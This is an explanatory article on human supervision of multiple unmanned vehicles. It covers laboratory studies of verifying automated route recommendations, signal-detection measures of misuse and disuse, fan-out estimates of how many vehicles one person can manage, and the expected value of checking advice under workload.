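# Supervising Several Unmanned Vehicles: How Competing Tasks Change the Value of Verifying Automated Advice

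## The supervisor's job and the experiment used to study it

An unmanned vehicle that steers itself still needs somebody to decide where it goes. One person at a control station can do this for several vehicles, usually with software that recommends the next move. Suppose a stretch of coast needs searching, and either a small aircraft or a boat could do it. The software recommends the boat. The operator can send it immediately with the press of a button, or first check the travel times, the weather on each route and the fuel to work out whether the boat is the better choice. Checking takes perhaps fifteen seconds, while a third vehicle waits for orders and somebody on the radio wants an answer.

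Whether the fifteen seconds are well spent depends on how often the software is wrong, how serious a wrong choice is, and how much the delay harms the other work. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have tried to measure parts of this trade-off in the laboratory. Much of the evidence comes from one computer task, which Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have used in a series of experiments.

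### Supervisory control and automated advice

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and intervenes, without steering them continuously. The term is based on an analogy with managing staff, who turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives a strict and a broad definition. Under the strict definition, the computer senses its surroundings, acts on them and corrects itself, with only blanket authorisation from the person. The broad definition also includes computers that digest information for display, or that turn a short command into detailed control actions without immediate feedback to the person. A vehicle that finds its own way along a route fits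 the strict definition, while software that only recommends which vehicle to send fits only the broad one.

The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. One supervisor with one computer can serve many subordinate systems this way, though the number is limited.

Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor cannot follow everything that happens in such a system, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full access to them. They therefore say that a well-designed system should, among other things, suggest courses of action or at least lay out the likely results of the alternatives. They add that an operator who does not trust the system may spend much more time checking it, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand.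 This behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to the operator, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

Verification means comparing automated advice with the underlying task information before accepting or rejecting it. For example, an operator verifies advice to send a boat by checking the travel times and the weather, rather than accepting it because the software was right yesterday. Reliability is the proportion of cases in which the advice is right. If reliability is 75%, the operator has a reason to follow the advice in general, but cannot tell from that figure which quarter of the cases it gets wrong.

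Misuse here means accepting wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting right advice. Parasuraman and Riley defined both more broadly in a 1997 paper. They used misuse for any overreliance on automation, including failure to monitor it, and disuse for neglect or underuse, which they often traced to false alarms. The narrower definitions suit experiments because a researcher can count how often someone accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice.

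Designers can give the operator two further kinds of information. Transparency means showing how the automation reached its advice and what results it predicts from following it. Confidence information is the automation's estimate, case by case, of how likely its advice is to be right. Both might help an operator spot bad advice, transparency by giving the operator something to inspect and confidence information by hinting at when inspection might be worthwhile, as when a message says the software is only "somewhat confident".

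### One mission, step by step

In the Australian task, each mission fills a single screen. This description follows *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), which tested 131 undergraduates. A map shows a search area and two vehicles, which may be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats, with a line for the route each would take. A mission statement also appears for realism but does not affect the answer.

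Three numbers next to each vehicle show its capabilities: the time it needs to reach the search area, its discoverability (how easily third parties could detect it) and its fuel consumption. Lower is better for all three. Another window shows the importance of each capability as a percentage, and these weightings change between missions. When the weightings are 80, 10 and 10, the participant only has to find the vehicle that is better on the capability weighted 80%. Weightings of 45, 45 and 10 are harder because no single capability decides the choice, so the participant has to find the vehicle that is better on two of the three.

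Four yellow symbols on the map represent environmental factors, such as rain or a thunderstorm. Each is marked with the capability it affects and the direction and size of the effect. A symbol changes a vehicle's score only if it lies on that vehicle's route, and symbols that lie on no route are distractions. Between one and three of the four matter on each mission, and the participant has to add or subtract their effects before comparing the vehicles.

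The software, which the researchers call the Recommender, does the same calculation and recommends one vehicle as Plan A, leaving the other as Plan B. The participant has 25 seconds to choose between them, and a mission without an answer counts as an error. The screen then shows whether the Recommender and the participant were each right. Each person did 200 missions in a session of about two hours, for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars.

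Before using the Recommender, the participants practised on 20 missions without it. They chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, and their correct decisions took about 14 seconds on average, more than half the time allowed. These figures give a rough idea of how quickly and accurately a beginner can work through a mission without advice.

### How the Recommender goes wrong

The Recommender in this experiment was right on 75% of missions, and participants knew from their training that it was "only reasonably reliable". When it proposed the wrong vehicle, it had missed a factor on a route, got a factor's effect wrong, or done both with different factors. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, give the example of a factor that adds 14 minutes to an aircraft's journey, for which the Recommender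 adds only 10. The mission below includes that error; the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Capability | Weighting | Ground vehicle | Aircraft, true score | Aircraft, Recommender's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 45% | 32 | 34 (20 + 14) | 30 (20 + 10) |
| Discoverability | 45% | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Fuel | 10% | 40 | 35 | 35 |

The ground vehicle is actually faster and harder to detect, so it leads on capabilities worth 90% of the weighting. But the Recommender's figures leave out four minutes, which makes the aircraft appear faster. They also show the aircraft using less fuel. Speed and fuel use are together worth 55%, so the aircraft becomes Plan A.

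An error in the sum does not always make the recommendation wrong. If the ground vehicle's time had been 26 rather than 32, the aircraft would have been slower with either figure, and the Recommender would have proposed the right vehicle despite the wrong sum. The researchers deliberately put harmless errors of this kind into 10% of the missions on which the advice was right, so that participants could not simply choose Plan B whenever they found a mistake. They also had to work out whether the mistake affected the recommendation.

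The display affects how hard an error is to find. In the low-transparency version, the Recommender's table shows only how much importance it gave to each capability, with larger rows for heavier weightings. To catch the slip above, the operator must redo the calculation from the map. The high-transparency version adds labels for the better and poorer vehicle on each capability, and bar graphs that show the calculation. The symbols above each bar show which factors the Recommender included, alongside the amount it added or subtracted. If it missed a factor, the symbol appears on the route but not on the graph. If it miscalculated one, the numbers differ, such as 14 on the map and 10 on the graph.

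The fuller display lets the operator compare instead of calculate, which should be quicker. But the operator still has to check the graph against the map, because the graph looks neat and consistent even when it is wrong, and nothing on it shows that a symbol is missing. An operator who studies only the graph has read the Recommender's reasoning without verifying it.

The task varies somewhat between papers, and some of the differences affect what the numbers mean. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, raised reliability to 80% and ran 150 missions per person. In their first experiment, participants had six seconds to view the mission before the advice appeared and then up to 24 seconds to decide. In their second, participants had 30 seconds with everything on screen from the start. Gegoff and colleagues allowed one minute and compared a Recommender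 of 65% reliability with one of 90%. They also asked participants to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, separately from whether its plan was right. They classed a mission as unreliable if the information contained any error, even a harmless one, so their "65%" Recommender proposed the right vehicle more than 65% of the time.

### What the task leaves out

The task presents one assignment at a time. Nothing else on the screen needs attention during a mission, no vehicle sent out earlier gets into trouble, and a choice on one mission does not affect the next. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that the task lacks the information complexity and multitasking of vehicle management in the field. It isolates the moment between planning and instructing in the five-step cycle and leaves out monitoring and intervening. Other experiments from the same group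 add a concurrent task, which the operator does without automated help and which competes for time and attention, or time pressure, which is a deadline short enough to limit how much the operator can examine. These experiments come closer to the situation of the operator with the radio call waiting, but they are also laboratory tasks for students.

Some of the simplifications make verification look better than it would in practice. The information on the map is always correct, so a participant who verifies carefully enough will always reach the right answer, but a real operator may be checking the software's advice against the same faulty weather report the software used. There are also only two options, so a participant who rejects a wrong Plan A has chosen correctly, whereas an operator in the field would still have to find a better plan. Participants also get immediate feedback after every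 mission, while an operator who sends the boat may never learn how the aircraft would have done.

Researchers use such a task because the alternatives are slow and rarely yield a known right answer. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a study of nuclear plant failures in which investigators had only four major events to work with, and reconstructing the operators' decisions in each took nearly 120 hours of work. The 2024 vehicle experiment collected about 26,000 decisions, a quarter of them made after wrong advice, and the correct choice was known in every case. The workshop's participants thought that research should begin with simple tasks and gradually add complexity. But they also thought that only experienced operators show real supervisory behaviour, and that no organisation should base its design recommendations strictly on laboratory results.

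### Measuring how well people use advice

The advice is either right or wrong, and the participant either accepts or rejects it, so every decision falls into one of four classes. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of right recommendations that the participant accepts. The correct rejection rate, CR, is the proportion of wrong recommendations that the participant rejects. Disuse is rejecting right advice, which happens at a rate of 1 − H, and misuse is accepting wrong advice, which happens at a rate of 1 − CR. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the participant accepted the right plan and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate, so their hit rates are not directly comparable with the others.

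Take an operator with a hit rate of .91 and a correct rejection rate of .73. Over 100 missions at 75% reliability, the decisions come out roughly like this:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (75 missions) | 68 hits | 7 cases of disuse |
| Advice wrong (25 missions) | 7 cases of misuse | 18 correct rejections |

The operator chooses correctly on about 86 or 87 missions out of 100, compared with 75 if they had accepted all the advice. The rate of misuse (27%) is three times the rate of disuse (9%), but the two errors occur equally often because correct advice is three times as common as wrong advice.

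Neither rate alone shows how well an operator tells good advice from bad, because an operator who starts accepting more recommendations of every kind will gain hits and lose correct rejections without getting any better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell a signal from background noise, separates this ability from the operator's willingness to accept advice. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how right it looks. The impressions vary, but right advice looks better on average than wrong advice, and the operator accepts whatever looks better than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between them.

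Both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate, F, which is the proportion of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts:

F = 1 − CR

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means the operator tends to agree with the advice.

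For the operator above, F is 1 − .73 = .27. The normal curve gives z(.91) = 1.34 and z(.27) = −0.61. Then

d′ = 1.34 − (−0.61) = 1.95

c = −½ (1.34 − 0.61) ≈ −0.36

The operator's negative c is reasonable, because when three recommendations in four are right, someone who is unsure about a particular one does well to lean towards accepting it. If misuse and disuse are equally harmful, the same theory puts the cut-off that would produce the most correct choices for someone with this sensitivity at a c of about −0.56, which is further towards agreement than our operator's. Moving there would raise the hit rate to about .94, lower the correct rejection rate to about .66 and leave d′ unchanged, for a gain of less than one more correct choice in every 200 missions. If sending the wrong vehicle on bad advice does more harm than overruling good advice, the best cut-off moves back towards disagreement.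 So to tell from c whether people rely too much on automation, one also has to know how reliable the advice is and how much harm each kind of error does.

The rates in this example are those that Tatasciore and colleagues report for the high-transparency missions of the 2024 experiment, for participants who received confidence information and for those who did not. The published means for sensitivity and bias differ slightly, with d′ at 2.13 for the first group and 2.18 for the second, and c at −0.39 and −0.40. They differ because the researchers calculated d′ and c for each person before averaging, and z is not linear. For example, two people with hit rates of .99 and .83 have an average hit rate of .91, but their z values average 1.64, whereas z(.91) is 1.34. Perfect scores also need an adjustment because z(1) is infinite. The researchers replace a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate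 of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of missions used to calculate the rate. A person who accepts all 75 correct recommendations in a block therefore gets a hit rate of .993.

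## How many vehicles one person can supervise

The missions in the Australian task arrive one at a time, so a participant can spend fifteen seconds checking the Recommender without delaying another vehicle. An operator with several vehicles in the field can't attend to the others during that check. How much this matters depends on how often each vehicle needs the operator and for how long. Robotics researchers have used these two quantities to estimate roughly how many vehicles one person can manage.

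### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long it then needs the operator, who has to understand the problem, decide what to do and enter the command. The estimate itself goes by the name of fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The formula comes from work on ground robots. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) applied it to unmanned aircraft. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator can attend to others in turn. If each vehicle runs for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others before the first needs help again, and so can supervise five in total.

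If each interaction includes a recommendation that the operator spends 12 seconds verifying, the interaction takes 42 seconds instead of 30, and fan-out falls to 120/42 + 1, or about 3.9. An operator who kept all five vehicles and verified every recommendation would need 210 seconds to attend to each vehicle once. But each vehicle would need help again 162 seconds after its previous interaction began, so it would wait 48 seconds each round. With four vehicles, the wait would fall to 6 seconds, and the operator could eliminate it, on average, by skipping one check in six.

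This calculation includes only the time that verification takes. A check that stops a bad order may also spare the operator a later rescue, effectively lengthening the neglect time. To offset the 12 seconds completely, the average neglect time would have to rise from 120 to 168 seconds. Whether it would rise that much depends on how often the advice is wrong and how quickly a wrong order leads to trouble, so fan-out is not enough to decide whether to verify.

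The formula also leaves the operator no spare time, because five vehicles that each need 30 seconds fill a 150-second round. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that interactions should take no more than about 70% of operating time. In the example, that limit lowers the estimate from 5 vehicles to 3.5 without verification, and from 3.9 to 2.7 with it.

### Queues and unnoticed problems

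Real vehicles can need attention at the same time. If two boats stop at the same moment and the operator needs 30 seconds for each, the second waits 30 seconds before the operator starts on it. Meanwhile, a third boat may have been drifting off course for two minutes without the operator noticing.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish the three kinds of waiting in this example. Interaction wait is the time a vehicle waits while the operator works on its problem. Queue wait is the time it waits for the operator to finish with another vehicle. Situation-awareness wait is the time before the operator realises that the vehicle needs help. This last wait can be especially long when performance declines gradually, because no single event draws the operator's attention. For example, a robot with a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope drifts further and further from its route.

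Their extended formula adds the second and third kinds to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queue wait + situation-awareness wait) + 1

Interaction wait does not appear separately because interaction time already includes it. If each interaction in the earlier example came with 10 seconds of queueing and 20 seconds of unnoticed trouble, the estimate would fall from five vehicles to three.

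The extended formula is hard to use for prediction because it requires waiting times, which depend on the number of vehicles the formula is meant to predict. It also counts each second a vehicle waits as a second of the operator's work, even though the operator may be busy with another vehicle then. Mitchell and colleagues did not calculate fan-out for their own simulation and left a comparison of the two formulas to later research.

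Switching between vehicles takes time too, since the operator has to recall what the next vehicle was doing and why. An interaction time measured with one vehicle will therefore be too short for someone supervising five. The number one person can supervise also depends on the type of vehicle, so a stated limit means little unless it specifies the type. The vehicle in the example takes up 30 seconds in every 150, or 20% of the operator's time, whereas a boat that runs for nine and a half minutes between 30-second interactions takes up 5%.

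### Four aircraft and a changing schedule

Mitchell and colleagues, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested their ideas with a simulated mission against enemy air defences. One person supervised four aircraft, which flew themselves but needed the operator to change their plans. The operator had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets, each with its own deadline. The 12 participants were mostly military officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft.

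Each participant used one of four versions of the scheduling software, so only three people tried each version.

| Version | Help from the software |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets, deadlines and arrival times |
| Passive | The same information on a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for postponing targets |
| Super active | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing unless the operator stopped it |

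Each participant completed a quiet session with seven events that required a change of plan, such as a new target or threat, and a busy session with 13. The busy session lowered performance and increased queue wait and situation-awareness wait. In the quiet session, the four versions of the software did not differ reliably in overall performance. In the busy session, the super active group scored reliably higher than the active group but did not differ reliably from the manual or passive group.

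The active group's difficulties are the most useful result for designers of advisory systems. The group's software warned of busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested asking headquarters to postpone a target. Participants spent much of their time on these requests. Headquarters approved a request with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the seconds left before the deadline, which gives about 86% at 15 minutes and 12% at one minute. Participants knew that early requests had a better chance, but often kept asking until the last moment while other aircraft waited. The active group had less interaction wait than the manual and passive groups, but in the busy session it had more queue wait than the super active group. Software can shorten the work on each vehicle and still increase the operator's total work by adding more to consider.

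Firing on a target that headquarters had withdrawn was the most serious error in the simulation. There were eight such errors, seven of them in the busy session, and the differences between versions were far from statistically significant, so the data do not support ranking the versions. The report's summary nonetheless stresses that the super active version led to more of these errors. The manual group also did badly on this measure, so the pattern does not suggest that too much automation was the only cause.

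The situation-awareness category made up most of the waiting, at 63% in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. Queue wait rose from 5% to 11%. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has a clear upper limit, however autonomous the vehicles are, because the person still has to notice what is happening.

The way the researchers classified waiting time weakens this conclusion somewhat. They attributed a wait to lost situation awareness unless the operator was working on the vehicle or turned to it promptly after finishing with another. If an operator deliberately gave up on one aircraft to save the other three, the resulting wait could therefore be counted as lost awareness. At least one overloaded participant did this, leaving an aircraft to circle a target for more than seven minutes while keeping up fairly well with the rest. The strong correlation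 between situation-awareness wait and poor performance (−0.89) also needs some caution, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds to the waiting time.

Automation that acts unless the operator objects can itself create time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues in which participants supervised four simulated aircraft and had a limited time to overrule the software. Shorter limits raised workload and worsened performance. Participants also tended to carry out the software's proposals by hand before the software could act. They may not have been evaluating the proposals properly, or they may not have trusted the software, but the experiment does not show which.

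### Seventy-six delivery drones

The numbers from drone delivery look high compared with those in these experiments. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports a study by Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing, in which six Wing pilots each supervised simulated deliveries for two one-hour sessions. In the first session, an average of about 27 or 31 drones were in the air, depending on the pilot's group. In the second, the average was about 76. Both sessions included encounters with crewed aircraft and a change to bad weather.

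The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, on a scale from 0 to 100 with overload starting at 60. Estimated workload averaged 28.5 and 29.4 for the two groups in the first session, and 29.2 with the larger number of drones. A computer model run with the experiment's average numbers of drones predicted much higher workloads of 78 for the smaller numbers and 92 for the larger. When asked what was happening and what they expected to happen next, the pilots answered about 93% of questions correctly in the first session and 96% in the second.

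These results do not justify Adams and colleagues' claim to "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones mean worse performance, because only six pilots took part and all of them did the session with more drones second. Many said they had been unsure what to expect the first time, so practice may have hidden an effect of the extra drones. Workload also rose slightly with more drones late in the task where two crewed aircraft appeared, although it stayed well below overload.

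Still, the result shows that the number of vehicles can be a poor guide to workload. Wing's drones receive and complete their orders without the pilot. In this experiment, the pilot's main decision was whether to stop further departures by pausing the system. More than half of the pilots' eye fixations in the second session were on the display of crewed air traffic, and only 19% were on Wing's delivery display. Checking a weather report takes about as long with 76 drones in the air as with 30, and a single command covers all of them. The operator in the fan-out example has to check a separate recommendation for each vehicle, so the Wing result gives little reason to think one person could do that for 76.

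Even with a light workload, the pilots did not notice everything. The weather report changed about two minutes into the last task of each session, and the pilots should then have paused operations. In the first session, four of the six answered a question incorrectly about two minutes after the change, mostly, it seems, because they had not yet reacted to the new report. Only one did so in the second session, perhaps because of practice and clearer briefings about when to expect weather updates. The delay resembles the situation-awareness wait in the MIT experiment, but these pilots' measured workload was moderate or low.

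### Letting the system choose the next vehicle

When vehicles need individual attention, the operator has to decide which one to help first. People often make this choice badly under time pressure, and a computer might make it better. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea with a simulated search inside a building. The operator sent robots to collect 22 objects in eight minutes, corrected their routes and helped them pick up each object by completing a visual search. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

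In the first experiment, 16 participants each worked with teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six robots. An operator with eight could have left a few outside and done as well as with six, but only three participants did so. Others sent in too many and had to spend the last minute trying to get them out, so the extra robots lowered the score.

Crandall and colleagues used the recordings to build a simulation of the whole team, including how long interactions lasted, how the robots performed when left alone, and how long operators took to choose the next robot. They could then change the order in which a simulated operator helped the robots and see how the score changed. They considered 24 possible priority orders for each of the eight minutes, about 110 billion combinations in all, and used a search algorithm to find a good one. The simulation predicted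 that following this plan with eight robots would raise the average score by nearly three points.

In a test of the plan, 12 new participants each supervised eight robots in three ways. In the manual version, participants chose the robots themselves. The guided version highlighted the robots the plan recommended but left the choice open. In the automatic version, the participant pressed a button and the computer selected the next robot. Participants' choices agreed with the plan about 50% of the time in the manual version, 60% in the guided version and over 95% in the automatic version.

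The automatic version had the lowest average score of the three, though the differences were not statistically significant. With only 12 participants, a modest difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The analysis also appears to have treated the 36 scores as coming from different people, which makes real differences harder to detect. Still, the scores showed no sign of the large improvement the simulation had predicted. Participants reported less mental workload in the automatic version, but eight of the 12 liked it least, and eight preferred the guided version. Some said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they might otherwise have missed.

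The method's main weakness is that directing people's attention changes how long they take. The simulation used interaction times from people who had chosen their own robots. When the computer chose, participants sometimes had to work out what the selected robot was doing, and interactions took about 1.6 seconds longer on average, which was enough to make the predictions too optimistic. The original forecast was already inaccurate because a more sensitive mouse wheel had cut the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15. The simulation predicted the results fairly well when the observed times were entered afterwards, but a system that directs an operator needs those times in advance.

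Verification would make these predictions harder. The 12-second check in the fan-out example is more than seven times as long as the delay that made them inaccurate, and operators do not verify every recommendation. A plan based on people who accept advice immediately would therefore send an operator who checks it to the next vehicle too soon.

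## What verifying advice is worth, and when operators do it

An operator who spends 12 seconds on each check and has five vehicles in the field cannot verify every recommendation without keeping some vehicles waiting, so the operator has to choose which recommendations to check. According to the main theories of attention in supervisory control, people make such choices by expected value. The expected value of a piece of information is how much looking at it is likely to further the operator's goals, given the chance that it changes the decision. For example, checking a boat's fuel has no value if the operator would send the boat whatever the gauge showed.

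### Where people look

In the 1960s, the American researcher John Senders studied people who had to watch several dials at once. He started from the sampling theorem of communications engineering, according to which an observer has to look 2W times per second to follow a signal whose highest frequency is W cycles per second. The observer therefore needs to look every five seconds at a needle that takes at least ten seconds to swing back and forth, but only every 30 seconds at one that takes at least a minute. Senders found that people did look more often at the faster dials, but they tended to look too often at the slow ones and not often enough at the fast ones.

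The sampling theorem leaves out how much each dial matters, but a later model by Christopher Wickens and his colleagues includes it. In their model, people are more likely to look at a place if they expect something to change there (expectancy) and if the change would matter to their task (value). An ideal observer would use only expectancy and value, but people also look more at things that stand out, such as a flashing light, and less at things that take effort to reach, such as a figure on another screen.

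An operator who verifies advice is looking for errors by the software. As the software becomes more reliable, each check is less likely to find one. Tatasciore and colleagues used this reasoning in their 2024 paper to predict that a low-confidence message would make operators check more carefully. In 2025 they used it to predict that operators who ask for a fuller explanation would read it more thoroughly than operators who receive it automatically.

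### Complacency and the optimal observer

When checking a display takes time from other tasks, even an operator who follows the best strategy will sometimes miss faults. Suppose the best strategy is to look at a certain display every ten seconds, and a fault appears on it for four seconds. The operator will miss the fault 60% of the time.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 against how researchers and accident investigators used the word "complacency". To call behaviour complacent, they wrote, is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). They thought the system's design might be to blame instead. On Moray's account, operators are complacent only if they look less often than an optimal observer would. Showing this requires a record of where the operator looked and a calculation of where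 they should have looked, not just a missed fault.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) attempted that calculation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than the model's optimal strategy, which by itself looks like complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency, presumably because growing complacency would have made monitoring worse.

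Some people still fall short of Moray's standard. The Aerossurance article describes a near miss in 2015 involving railway workers near Doncaster in England. They had walked back along the line safely with trains running, and after lunch they did so again without asking for the trains to be stopped. The team later agreed that complacency had been a factor. One safe walk is very weak evidence of safety, because if a train endangered one walk in 50, the first would still pass without incident 98% of the time. When the possible loss is a life and the precaution causes only a short delay, an optimal observer takes the precaution.

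In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best sampling strategy was the same at every level of automation reliability. That result applies to the costs and tasks of one simulation. When an operator has to accept or reject a recommendation, the value of checking it depends heavily on the automation's reliability.

### What one check gains

The gain from verifying a recommendation, compared with simply accepting it, depends on five quantities:

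- r, the reliability of the advice;
- d, the chance that a check catches wrong advice;
- f, the chance that a check leads the operator to reject right advice;
- L, the loss from choosing the wrong vehicle;
- C, the cost of the check to the operator's other work.

An operator who accepts without checking chooses wrongly whenever the advice is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − r)L. An operator who checks still accepts some wrong advice, rejects some right advice and pays C, so the expected loss is (1 − r)(1 − d)L + rfL + C. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the net gain from checking:

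net gain = L[(1 − r)d − rf] − C

The following example applies simple decision theory to invented values and is not a result from any of the experiments. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong recommendations (d = .8) but also leads the operator to reject 5% of right ones (f = .05), and a wrong choice results in a loss of 10 units (L = 10).

| Reliability | Wrong choices per 100 if the operator accepts everything | Wrong choices per 100 if the operator checks everything | Gain per check, before C |
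|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.35 |
| .75 | 25 | 8.75 | 1.625 |
| .60 | 40 | 11 | 2.9 |

Checking advice that is 60% reliable produces about eight times the net reduction in wrong choices as checking advice that is 90% reliable, partly because wrong advice is four times as common and partly because the operator has fewer right recommendations to reject by mistake. At 90% reliability, an operator who checks everything makes 6.5 wrong choices per 100, and 4.5 of them come from overruling good advice. If d is the share of wrong advice the operator catches and f is the share of right advice the operator rejects, checking causes more wrong choices than it prevents once reliability passes d/(d + f), which is about 94% here. Above that level, the operator would do better to accept everything, even with unlimited time to check.

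If the operator ignores the advice and works out the answer independently with accuracy a, then d is a, f is 1 − a, and the net gain simplifies to L(a − r) − C. The beginners in the 2024 vehicle experiment chose correctly on about 83% of their practice missions. With a Recommender that is right 75% of the time, a beginner with that accuracy would make eight more correct choices per 100 by ignoring it. With one that is right 80% of the time, as in the 2025 experiments, the beginner would make three more.

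Verification should do better than this, because operators who disagree with the software can take that as a reason to look again. In the 2024 experiment, participants with the fuller display made between 11 and 12 more correct choices per 100 than they would have by accepting all the advice. Careful checking can probably achieve more, since this figure includes any missions on which participants did not check at all.

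### What a warning is worth at different workloads

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time on half its recommendations and 60% of the time on the other half, so that it is right 75% of the time overall. An operator who cannot tell the two halves apart does best by checking everything if C is below 1.625 and nothing otherwise. If the software labels its less reliable recommendations "low confidence", the operator can check only those. The next table gives the average net gain per recommendation for each policy.

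| Cost of a check (C) | Check everything | Check only low-confidence advice | Check nothing | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.525 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 2 | −0.375 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −1.375 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The label's value is how much better the best policy performs with it than without it. When a check costs almost nothing, the operator should check every recommendation and can ignore the label. At a cost of 3, even the low-confidence recommendations are not worth checking. The label helps between these extremes, most of all at a cost of 1.625, where it is worth about 0.64 per recommendation.

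If C rises with the operator's workload, a confidence display should be most useful at intermediate workloads. This prediction comes from arithmetic, and testing it would require an experiment that varies the workload. The vehicle task has no competing work, so its participants are probably near the top of the table. This may be one reason confidence information brought no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment.

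The table also illustrates Moray's argument. Without the label, an operator who faces a cost of 2 should accept every recommendation, including all the wrong ones, so their rate of misuse will be 100%. An equally skilled operator who faces a cost of 1 should check everything, and their rate of misuse will be 20%. Neither operator is complacent, but a researcher could not tell that from the two rates alone.

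### Where the calculation could go wrong

Operators have only an impression of r, based on what they have been told and what they have seen. An operator who believes the advice is 90% reliable when it is really 75% will expect a check to gain only 0.35. If C is 1, they will skip the check and lose 0.625 each time. Labels can also mislead. If "low-confidence" recommendations were no less reliable than the rest, an operator who checked only those would get half the benefit of checking everything.

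The calculation also uses the same loss for both kinds of mistake. Sending a boat into a storm on bad advice may be far worse than overruling good advice and sending a slightly slower aircraft. If the loss is 10 for accepting wrong advice and 2 for rejecting right advice, checking advice that is 90% reliable gains 0.71 before subtracting C. This is twice the earlier figure, so even highly reliable advice may be worth verifying.

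A more serious problem is that an operator outside the laboratory may check the advice against the same faulty information the software used. If the operator's weather report contains the software's error in a quarter of the cases where the advice is wrong, d falls from .8 to .6 and the gain at 75% reliability falls from 1.625 to 1.125. The software's errors may also be related to each other. Software that has misplaced a storm will give bad advice about every vehicle near it, so an operator who catches the first error learns something about the rest, which makes the first check worth more than the formula gives.

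Finally, d may be lower for low-confidence recommendations, where the operator needs it most. Software often assigns low confidence because a case is complicated, and complicated cases are hard for people too. If d is only .5 for these recommendations, checking one gains 1.7 instead of 2.9. With C at 2, checking is then no longer worthwhile, so the label loses all its value. The operator can also reduce both C and d by checking more quickly and less carefully.

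For these reasons, the exact thresholds are unsuitable as design advice, but the general pattern is more robust. As long as checking brings a larger gain for some recommendations than for others, a cue that separates the two kinds is most useful when the loss from making a check falls between the two gains.

### Operators who could choose how much to see

If people verify according to expected value, they should ask for more information when it is worth more to them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their two 2025 experiments by letting participants choose between the low- and high-transparency displays on each mission. Participants in a pilot study had been more reluctant to choose the high-transparency display than the researchers expected, so the researchers minimized the drawbacks of choosing it by making it appear at once and without cluttering the screen.

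In the first experiment, participants rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 after the six-second preview, which hid the vehicles' scores. On 50 missions they then chose a display, and on the others the computer assigned one. Each mission was labeled high or low risk, and participants knew that a wrong choice would reduce their bonus, and by more on high-risk missions. The second experiment had no preview, difficulty ratings or risk labels. On the 50 missions where participants had a choice, they started with the low-transparency display and could click a button for the fuller one at any time.

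| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Share of missions on which they chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| People who sometimes chose it | 57 | 55 |
| People who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

People differed widely, which the averages don't show. Among the 57 who used both displays in the first experiment, the missions on which they chose the fuller display had an average difficulty rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for their other missions. In the second experiment, 63% of those who chose the fuller display at least once said they based the choice on difficulty, citing, for example, missions with several relevant environmental factors or harder combinations of weightings.

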